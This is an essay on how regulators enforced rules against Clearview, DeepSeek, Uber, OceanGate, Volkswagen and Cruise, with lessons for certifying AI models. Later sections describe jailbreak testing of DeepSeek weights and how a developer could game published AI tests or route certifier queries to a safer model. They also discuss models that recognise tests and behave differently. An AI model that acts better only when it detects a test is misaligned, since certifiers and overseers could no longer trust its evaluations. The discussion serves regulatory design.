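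An order to a foreign company works only if the state controls something the company values more than what it would give up by obeying. This might be access to customers, the use of assets within the country, or freedom for its executives to travel there. Suppose a developer makes €3 million a year in a country where compliance would cost €10 million a year. The developer would do better to leave than to comply, even if the state can shut it out completely. The calculation was probably easy for DeepSeek in Italy, since its chatbot was free.

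A company's departure from the market can still be a good result for the regulator. If DeepSeek stopped serving Italians altogether, it would no longer collect their prompts, which was the Garante's main concern. But shutting Clearview out of the European market does not protect Europeans, because the company, based in New York, can still copy their photographs and sell searches to police forces elsewhere. A dangerous AI model could also harm people in a country where its developer has never sought customers. In those cases threatening to close a market does little, and the state needs some power over the company's assets or the people who run it.

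### App stores as enforcers

When a company wants nothing from the state, a regulator can turn to an intermediary that wants something. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app as illegal content to Apple and Google, which run the two largest app stores.

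The commissioner used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets people report content they believe is illegal, and the platform must review the report and decide what to do. It did not give the commissioner the power to order a removal. Apple and Google still offered the app in their German stores in January 2026.

Apple and Google had some reason to hesitate. Berlin's case rested on the GDPR's rules for transferring personal data out of the EU. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that those rules probably don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines use almost exactly this situation as an example. DeepSeek would still have to obey the GDPR's other rules, including those on security, which the Garante had cited. But the notice left two private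 companies to settle a difficult legal question, and different national regulators could have sent them conflicting notices.

App stores could still be effective enforcers despite this failure. Apple and Google have staff, revenue and property in Europe, so they would find it much harder than DeepSeek to defy a binding order. A certification law could require them to remove an app once the regulator had formally found that its model lacked a certificate. They would then only have to check the official finding instead of resolving a legal dispute themselves.

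People can still reach a service after an app store ban. After DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian stores, people could use the website, and those who already had accounts kept their access. Some Huawei phones come with DeepSeek preinstalled, according to Microsoft research that Christakis and Raj cite.

### Downloaded weights

DeepSeek also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and run the model. Users who download the weights can run R1 on their own computers without DeepSeek's app or servers. Those copies would still have worked if Apple and Google had removed the app from every phone in Germany.

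Running a DeepSeek model on a user's own computer partly addresses a privacy regulator's concerns, because no prompts go to China. It would not help a safety regulator, since any dangerous ability is in the weights themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the weights of DeepSeek's models locally and tested them with 17 well-known jailbreaks. The models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models tested.

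The centre also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators had no discernible effect on the company's worldwide growth. But the download figure is weak evidence about the privacy orders, because those orders covered the chatbot, not the model weights. The chatbot's share of use stayed low in Europe and North America, where regulators were most active, though people there had plenty of alternatives and many governments had barred their own staff from using it.

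By early 2026, other developers had made their own versions of DeepSeek-R1. A search on Hugging Face returned more than 1,000, and an order against DeepSeek would not have deleted any of them.

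## Uber's self-driving cars and OceanGate's submersible: operators who said the rule did not cover them

Clearview and DeepSeek denied from abroad that European law applied to them. Two American companies made similar denials at home, where officials could reach their offices, staff and equipment. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous. California ended the test within about a week. OceanGate took paying customers, whom it called "mission specialists", to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible that no outside body had certified. Nobody stopped the company before the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

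### Uber's argument about the word "autonomous"

California's Vehicle Code requires a company to have a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. The code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without active physical control or monitoring by a human. The definition excludes driver-assistance systems, such as automatic lane-keeping, that can't drive the car unless a person controls or monitors it.

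Uber began testing its self-driving cars, which were modified Volvo SUVs, on 14 December with an employee at the wheel of each. The DMV ordered it to stop the same day. Uber refused, saying that the rules were meant for fully autonomous vehicles, as Reed reported in *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016). Its cars needed someone to watch them at all times, so Uber classed them with ordinary cars that have driver-assistance features.

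The wording gave Uber's argument some support, since a system too unreliable to leave unsupervised is arguably not capable of driving alone. But the testing rules required a trained driver in the seat of every test car, so on Uber's reading the permit would have covered almost nothing that companies were then doing.

The permit cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*. The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* reports that 20 other manufacturers were testing under one. Permit holders also had to report crashes and the occasions when the driver took over from the software, and Uber may have cared more about keeping those figures private than about the fee.

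### How California ended the test

On 21 December, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. According to *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016), the official reason was that the DMV had issued the registrations improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles. The DMV could have asked a court for an injunction instead, but the cars would have kept driving while the two sides argued about the definition.

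Every car on a public road needs a registration, whether a person or a computer is driving, so Uber could not claim to be exempt from this requirement. The company stopped the test that day.

Only test vehicles need to be marked as such, so Uber could still have challenged the revocation in court by repeating its argument that its cars were not test vehicles. But its cars would have been parked during the case, whereas before the revocation Uber could keep testing while it argued.

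A fine raises *F* in Becker's inequality, but a rich company may decide the violation is worth the fine. Revoking the registrations reduced *G*, because Uber gained nothing from test cars it couldn't drive.

The DMV also made it easy for Uber to return. Its director, Jean Shiomoto, promised to speed up Uber's permit application, KQED reported, and The Drive put the likely wait at 72 hours. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, but by then it had found another place to test.

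### The move to Arizona and the crash in Tempe

On the day Uber stopped its self-driving car test in San Francisco, it said it was looking at where it could redeploy the cars (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber Suspends Its Self-Driving Car Test in San Francisco*). It trucked them to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company and advertised his state's light regulation.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, also a Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

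The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and it never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to act. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

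Uber's whole legal argument in San Francisco had rested on having a person watch the road, but the NTSB found that in Arizona the company had done little to make sure its operators were watching. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber had not adequately recognised that risk. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

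Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, while its rival Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

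The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's inattention. It listed Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads, and still had none when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit an application explaining how they would deal with inattentive operators, and have experts assess it before granting a permit.

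California's permit might not have saved Herzberg, since it did not require a second operator and a company could have satisfied it with weak supervision. But in California, Uber left behind a regulator that had shown it would act quickly. Arizona could also stop the tests, but Ducey suspended them only after the crash.

### OceanGate's passengers

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, run by its co-founder Stockton Rush, built a submersible called the Titan to take customers to the Titanic. Builders of such vessels usually pay a classification society, a private body such as the American Bureau of Shipping, to check the design and construction against published rules. OceanGate had used one for its first submersible, the Antipodes, but did not use one for the Titan, whose hull was an unusual carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium ends. Rush claimed that classification societies held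 back innovation.

The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025). Coast Guard regulations require a certificate of inspection for a submersible that carries even one paying passenger. But the agency's policy was to certify passenger submersibles only to a depth of 150 feet, roughly the limit for rescue divers, and the Titanic lies at about 12,600 feet. So OceanGate could not have obtained a certificate for Titanic dives however safe its vessel was, whereas Uber could have had its permit within days for $150.

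The best defense of OceanGate is that the depth limit left it no lawful way to take paying passengers to the Titanic. Industry leaders told investigators that the limit might be encouraging operators to break the rules, and the investigators recommended that the Coast Guard review it. Still, OceanGate could have chosen not to sell the trips.

OceanGate instead used an exemption for research vessels. A local Coast Guard officer could designate a submersible as an oceanographic research vessel, and it could then carry scientists with almost no inspection. OceanGate began calling its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". Some had paid $7,500 to $40,000 for early expeditions, and two paid $100,000 and $150,000 for Titan dives in 2021. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's investigators, many customers did no scientific work. One customer on a 2020 expedition in another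 OceanGate submersible said people could help if they wanted to or "just be an observer and passenger".

The new title had no legal effect, because someone who pays to be on board is a passenger for hire, whatever the operator calls them. But different Coast Guard officers applied the research exemption differently, and OceanGate took advantage of this. In 2012 the Coast Guard's Miami office refused a designation for the Antipodes, then limited it to college students training as scientists, so OceanGate went back to the San Francisco office, where it had obtained one the year before. Officials there also objected to its plan to carry investors. The company replied that the dives would support two non-profit organisations, one of them its own foundation, and began routing customers' payments through that foundation.

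OceanGate operated its next submersible, Cyclops I, for three years in four Coast Guard districts before obtaining a designation. It sought neither a designation nor a certificate for the Titan.

### International waters

In 2017 an OceanGate employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that taking paying passengers to the Titanic would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush said he would register the Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him.

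OceanGate's plan to register the Titan in the Bahamas failed because the country would register only submersibles that a classification society had approved. The company asked about the requirements in 2019 but never applied. Two years later, its lawyer told a federal court that the Titan was registered in the Bahamas.

American law still applied to OceanGate when it dived on the high seas. The investigators treated the Titan as a vessel of the United States because an American company owned it. The submersible also made 26 dives in Washington State waters, counting both of its successive hulls. But the high seas lacked inspectors. The international guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary, and the main treaty on ship safety applies to ships with more than 12 passengers, while the Titan carried five people, including its pilot.

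### Warnings and a complaint that nobody investigated

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He met Rush the next day and argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later. In March more than 20 submersible professionals backed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practice. A professional society's committee had drafted the letter. The society never formally sent it, but Rush received a copy and was displeased.

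The fired director complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects seamen from retaliation for reporting safety problems. OSHA emailed the Coast Guard about the case on 26 February 2018, but the officer it wrote to never received the message. In June OceanGate sued the director for sharing confidential information with OSHA. The investigator recognised the lawsuit as a possible attempt at intimidation, but he had a large backlog and never started work on the complaint. The director withdrew it in December, after ten months, citing the emotional toll on him and his wife.

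The U.S. Coast Guard's investigators called this a missed opportunity and thought early action might have led OceanGate to comply or give up. Their view seems reasonable but slightly too optimistic about the complaint procedure, since OSHA's job was to decide whether OceanGate had punished an employee unlawfully. Only the Coast Guard could have inspected the submersible, and the director never contacted it himself.

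In April 2019, an experienced submersible pilot on a test dive heard noises like gunshots from the hull and told Rush that they suggested a defect. The next month, another pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull. OceanGate scrapped the hull but told customers that it had postponed the expedition because of trouble with the support ship.

OceanGate built a second hull and took it no deeper than 170 metres before starting passenger trips to the Titanic, at 3,840 metres. In July 2022 everyone aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from a dive. The hull's sensors recorded a lasting change in how it bent under pressure, but nobody at the company analysed the data properly. OceanGate then left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for most of the winter. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of 3,346 metres, killing Rush, a Titanic expert and three customers.

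### Permissions and partners OceanGate needed

OceanGate's operations depended on other people's approval. The investigation shows several points at which someone might have done what the DMV did to Uber.

| What OceanGate used | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the wreck | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Decided in 2021, 2022 and 2023 that the dives needed no authorisation |
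| Rush's captain's credential | The Coast Guard | Issued it after Rush overstated the Titan's size |
| A support ship | Private owners subject to Canadian law | One withdrew in 2019; others took the work |
| A port in Newfoundland | Canadian authorities | Let the expeditions leave each summer |

NOAA came closest to having a registration it could revoke. American law forbids anyone under US jurisdiction from disturbing the Titanic without authorisation, and applicants must describe their safety policies and their team's qualifications. OceanGate promised to "look but don't touch", so NOAA concluded that the law did not apply. It had assessed the risk to the wreck, which was its legal responsibility, but not the risk to the submersible's passengers.

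On the July 2022 dive that ended with the bang, the Titan became entangled in the wreckage. OceanGate left this out of its report to the federal court that oversees the site. NOAA had no power to demand its own report because it had not required OceanGate to get authorisation. In May 2023, NOAA again told OceanGate that it did not need authorisation.

Taking away Rush's captain's credential would have been a weaker way to stop him. He obtained it by claiming that the Titan measured 26 gross register tons, but the Coast Guard later estimated 4. The credential covered only inland waters, so it had never entitled him to pilot the Titan in the Atlantic, and he might have carried on without it.

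The support ship looks more promising, because the Titan could not reach the dive site without one. In 2019 the operators of a Norwegian-flagged ship pulled out because they feared Canada might impound it. This is imperfect evidence, since OceanGate's cracked hull would have stopped that year's expedition anyway. But the operators had a valuable ship to lose and took the legal risk more seriously than Rush did. If Canada had said clearly that it would hold any ship carrying an uncertified passenger submersible, OceanGate might have struggled to hire another.

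By contrast, in 2021 Canada's fisheries department wrote a letter supporting OceanGate's work and discussed using its submersibles for research. Canadian investigators have since called for regulatory oversight, according to The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion*.

Investigators of the implosion would have recommended that the Coast Guard refer Rush for possible prosecution had he survived, and they sought no civil penalties because OceanGate had permanently ceased its maritime operations. The estate of the French explorer who died on board is seeking $50 million. OceanGate told a Washington State court that it had spent nearly a year asking the estate for evidence of those damages and had received none, according to Law360's *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs*. A customs form cited in the NTSB's *Hull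 Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) listed the combined value of the Titan and its launch platform as about $4.2 million, and Rush had lent the company $1.85 million in its last year to keep it running. Larger fines would have done little to deter a company so short of money.

### Why California succeeded

Uber announced its test, and OceanGate advertised its dives and invited television crews. Better detection in California therefore does not explain the difference between the two cases.

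California's rule was also the less clear of the two. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle left Uber an arguable case, whereas the passenger rule depended on payment, and OceanGate's customers had plainly paid. The passenger rule went unenforced because no single office both knew what OceanGate was doing and controlled something it needed. Local Coast Guard officers, OSHA, NOAA and the Canadian authorities each dealt with part of the business. In California, one department issued both the testing permit and the registration, and it could see the cars on the road.

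Better drafting can still remove some arguments that a rule does not apply. U.S. Coast Guard investigators proposed requiring any American submersible that carries someone other than its owner to meet a recognised classification society's standards. Under that rule it would not matter whether the occupant was a passenger, a scientist or a mission specialist. An AI law could similarly cover any model that outsiders can use and that exceeds a capability or computing threshold, whether the developer calls it a product, a preview or a research release. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, let providers judge whether their systems pose a significant risk.

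### A second permit for AI developers

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a car registration is probably permission to run a large data centre. The operator may need building permits, a connection to the electricity grid and air-quality permits for its own generators. Like Uber's registrations, these don't depend on what the developer calls its model. Losing power would also stop a training run at once. A developer that rents computers holds none of these permits, so the state would have to put pressure on its landlord or cloud provider.

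Other permissions are easier to give up. A developer can do without federal contracts, as Uber could do without testing in San Francisco. A company that also runs a bank or sells medical devices has more to lose, but most AI laboratories do neither.

An authority also needs a lawful reason to withdraw a permit, and the DMV's reason concerned the registrations themselves. An air-quality agency that cancelled a generator permit because a model lacked a safety certificate would probably lose in court, much as the Pentagon did after it used its procurement powers to punish Anthropic. To avoid this, legislators could write the certification law so that, for instance, any data centre above a certain size that trains frontier models needs a valid certificate to operate. They would also have to limit the damage to others. Revoking 16 car registrations inconvenienced only Uber, but cutting power to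 a data centre might take a hospital's records or another company's website offline.

Even a well-designed second permit would be less effective against AI than against cars, because Uber and OceanGate both relied on physical equipment that officials could find and seize. Police could have stopped and towed an unregistered Volvo. The Titan was 22 feet long and crossed North America on a flatbed truck, so officials who wanted to detain it could easily have found it.

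Uber's move to Arizona took the danger away from California's residents, even though it put people elsewhere at risk. But an AI developer that loses a data centre in one state can copy its model to servers in another and keep serving the same customers. If the model is small enough to run on ordinary rented machines, the interruption might last only a few hours. Withdrawing a permit would do more during training, when a frontier developer may depend on one large site that it cannot quickly replace.

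## Volkswagen and Cruise: certified companies that deceived the regulator

Volkswagen and Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had permission and misled the officials who granted it, whereas Uber and OceanGate claimed that they needed none. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. After a crash in San Francisco, Cruise did not tell regulators that its car had dragged a woman along the street.

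### Software that recognised the test

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emissions standards. In the standard test, the car is driven through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn while it stays in place. Every manufacturer therefore faces the same test and knows in advance exactly what it will involve.

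In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to recognise when the car was being tested. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

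Volkswagen's software ran the emissions controls fully when it detected a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted NOx (Yacobucci 2015). Repeating the official test would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars passed it every time.

The cheating began with the 2009 models and continued into the 2016 models. Around 2012 some parts started to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also had the software check the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests better. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold, telling regulators and customers that the update dealt with durability and emissions problems.

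### How road measurements exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesel cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured the exhaust with portable equipment. The results, published in March 2014, showed that certain Volkswagens emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The team didn't need access to Volkswagen's code or help from the company.

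The EPA and the California Air Resources Board then asked Volkswagen to explain. For more than 18 months, its employees supplied data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. This explanation was believable for a while because cars often perform differently on the road than in a laboratory.

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained "defeat devices", the legal term for such software, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. According to the EPA's formal notice to the company, Volkswagen confessed only once it was clear that the EPA and the California board would not certify its 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. The regulators had been asking questions for a year and a half, but refusing the next certificate threatened the company's future sales.

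A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests to find defeat devices, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

### American and European penalties

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. In 2016 it had already agreed to two settlements, worth $15.7 billion together, over the cars on the road and the environmental harm. Volkswagen offered to buy back most of the cars or, where regulators approved a repair, to fix them. It also had to accept an outside monitor for at least three years and test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to catch it.

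The total was about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each car. Suppose Volkswagen had expected to earn $3,000 on each one. By Becker's inequality, a $34,000 penalty should have deterred the company if it saw more than a 9% chance of being caught. It cheated anyway, perhaps because its managers thought the chance was lower or expected a much smaller penalty. The engineers also had their own jobs to think about, and admitting failure in 2006 may have looked worse to them than a scandal that might never come.

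The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* gives the maximum criminal fine as twice the gain or twice the loss from the crime, whichever was greater. This formula keeps the limit from becoming trivial for a large company. But a fine of twice the gain is enough to deter on its own only when the chance of punishment is above one half.

American prosecutors had more trouble reaching individuals. They indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, but five were believed to be in Germany, which generally doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States. Officers arrested the sixth, Oliver Schmidt, that month during a visit to Miami. He later received seven years in prison, and James Liang, an engineer who had pleaded guilty separately, received 40 months. In 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison.

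European authorities started with weaker powers, although the EU had also banned defeat devices. A carmaker's approval from one national authority was valid throughout the EU. Other countries could do little more than temporarily refuse to register new cars, and the European Commission could neither order a recall nor fine a manufacturer. Germany's vehicle authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015, but most owners got a software repair and no buyback offer.

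German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars sold worldwide, or less than €100 a car. The American criminal and civil penalties, excluding the 2016 settlements, came to about $7,300 a car. Since September 2020, new EU rules have allowed the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, although it was already in the outermost lane. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before stopping again.

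The first collision was the other driver's fault, and Cruise's managers were busy correcting news reports that blamed their car. But the second movement revealed a flaw in Cruise's system, so a safety regulator most needed to know about that. More than 100 employees knew about the second movement before the company briefed officials on 3 October, according to findings by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise published.

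That day a Cruise employee called the California Public Utilities Commission, which permits companies to carry passengers. He said the car had stopped immediately on impact but did not mention the dragging. The commission received the full video 16 days later, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

Cruise also held a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise tried to show footage of the whole event, but the part with the dragging did not play, and nobody described it aloud. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the crash. Another report ten days after the accident also left it out. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company.

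Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself". This is a fair explanation of the NHTSA call, since Cruise sent the agency the footage later that day, which a company determined to hide the dragging would hardly have done. But it does not explain well the telephone call, which had no video, or the two written reports.

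In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

### The loss of the permits

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver. In the order, quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars’ Safety*, the department said that Cruise had not shown it the second movement either, and that it had learned of the movement from another agency.

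The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons for the suspension, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise could apply to get the suspended permits back once it met the department's requirements. It kept its permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could still have developed its software on California's roads.

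Unlike Uber, Cruise held permits, and the regulations expressly allowed the department to suspend them for misrepresentation. Cruise's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars depended on those permits, so it was suspended too. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, although California could not have ordered either step in other states.

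The DMV moved much faster than the regulators who dealt with Volkswagen. Its evidence was simpler, since a video could show whether a car had dragged someone. The emissions agencies had two sets of measurements that disagreed, and Volkswagen could keep offering new explanations for the difference.

### The fines compared with the permit

| Consequence for Cruise | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of driverless permits | October 2023 | No driverless service for more than a year |
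| Settlement with the injured woman | After the crash | $8 million |
| State fine for withholding information | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA penalty for incomplete crash reports | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with at least two years of extra reporting |
| Criminal fine for the false report | November 2024 | $500,000, with a three-year agreement that suspends prosecution |

Under the settlement reported by SFist (2024), the state fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information. According to Claims Journal (2024), this was the most the commission could impose. Under state law, this penalty is an alternative to suspending a permit. The commission's 2023 ruling also mentioned a provision for public utilities that allows penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. If the commission had applied that provision for each of the 15 days, the fine could have reached $1.5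 million, which is still a small sum for a subsidiary of GM.

The three fines add up to $2.1 million, less than Cruise lost on an average day. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cruise had made operating losses of more than $10 billion since GM bought control of it in 2016, or over $3 million a day.

Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise needed to persuade GM that a profitable service was coming and could no longer run a robotaxi service at all. The lost income mattered little, since Cruise had earned less than $500 million in those eight years. GM reduced its spending, and Cruise's chief executive and several other senior staff left. Mathews (2024) wrote that GM's executives kept promising the robotaxis would return until the company stopped funding them in December 2024.

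The suspension was probably not the only reason Cruise closed. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market", according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Cruise had lost so much money that it might have closed anyway. The $112,500 fine seems very unlikely to have contributed to the decision.

### Tests that an AI developer cannot prepare for

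A published set of test questions for AI models has the same weakness as a published driving test. A dishonest developer could train its model to give safe answers only to those questions. It could also detect requests from the certifier's account and send them to a safer model, much as Volkswagen's software looked for a motionless steering wheel to detect an emissions test.

Certifiers can make such deception harder by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and running the model on their own computers. The European Commission's testing powers under the AI Act should help. After release, a certifier could buy access under names the developer does not recognise and compare the released model's answers with those of the version it approved.

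The West Virginia researchers had an easier task than an AI certifier would. NOx emissions have a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, while testers may disagree about whether a model's answers reveal a dangerous ability. A developer could exploit that disagreement to delay a regulator for months. The law could set a deadline for explaining a serious discrepancy and suspend the certificate if the developer misses it.

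Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing should start much earlier. It says that checking the finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, which arose during development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Volkswagen's case gives the argument some support, since the defeat device was in the company's code for years. But an embedded evaluator depends on the developer's cooperation, whereas the road test needed only a few cars, so a regulator should want both kinds of check.

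Checks also have to continue after certification because models change. Volkswagen used a software update to improve its cheating about five years after the first affected cars went on sale. An AI developer can replace a model on its servers overnight, and customers may not notice. A certificate should therefore identify the exact version it covers, and the certifier should be able to confirm that customers are using that version.

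### When the model recognises the test

AI models increasingly recognise that they may be in a test, which the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses as one of the problems for oversight.

A model that behaves differently when tested resembles a defeat device, but its developer may have done nothing dishonest. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and its developer may be the first to report the problem. Anthropic, for example, found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how much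 this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is about incomplete measurement and does not accuse Anthropic of fraud.

A regulator should punish a developer that knows its model behaves worse outside tests and hides this, because the developer has deceived the certifier. If the developer reports the problem, a fine would only discourage other developers from looking for similar problems. The certifier might still have to refuse the certificate, because test results are weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

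### Informants and false statements

Employees at both companies knew about the deception long before regulators did. At Volkswagen, some disagreed about the project at an early meeting, and in July 2012 engineers explained the defeat device to senior managers. Prosecutors allege that two of those managers encouraged further concealment. In August 2015 an employee told California officials about the two modes, against supervisors' instructions. If employees had had a safe way to report the device in 2012, regulators might have learned about it three years earlier.

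Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to report their employer if they expect never to work in the industry again. The US securities regulator also pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. A percentage reward works badly where fines are low. Under a state AI law with a maximum fine of $1 million, a 30% share would be only $300,000, probably less than many researchers at frontier developers earn in a year.

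Higher penalties for false statements would therefore help with detection as well as deterrence. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but caps the penalty at the same $1 million. Developers would find it harder to treat a penalty as a business expense if the limit were based on their gain, as it was in Volkswagen's case. The law should also cover omissions without requiring proof of intent. The California Public Utilities Commission's rule against misleading it works this way, so the commission could pursue Cruise without first settling why its employee had left out the dragging. The law could then reserve heavier penalties for companies proven to have meant to deceive.

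Suspending a certificate would cost a successful AI developer much more in lost sales than it cost Cruise. If a model brings in $55 million a day, a 30-day suspension costs its developer about $1.65 billion in revenue. But officials might hesitate to suspend a popular model over a false report, because it may have hundreds of millions of users, while few people depended on Cruise's robotaxis. The DMV let Cruise keep its permit for testing with a safety driver, which suggests a threat that an AI regulator could more easily carry out. It could suspend only a model's riskiest functions, or refuse to certify the developer's next model until the developer has corrected the record.

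## Binance and Tornado Cash: unlicensed money transmission

Running a money-transfer business without the required licence is a federal crime in the United States, even if nobody is harmed. Prosecutors have used that law against Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, which is software that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. A jury convicted Storm in August 2025, but nobody could switch off the core of Tornado Cash, because its developers had permanently given up control of it.

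### A crime that needs no victim

Section 1960 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly run, supervise or have a share in a business that transmits money without a licence, according to Justia's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses* (2022). The maximum prison term is five years.

A business can break section 1960 in three ways, according to the law firm Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025). It can operate without a state licence where state law makes that a crime, fail to register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), or transmit money that it knows comes from a crime or will support one.

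Under the statute, a defendant can be guilty of operating without a required state licence even if they didn't know the business needed one. Coin Center, a group that defends cryptocurrency developers, notes that for a failure to register, the text doesn't require the defendant to know that registration was required either. Prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knowingly ran the business.

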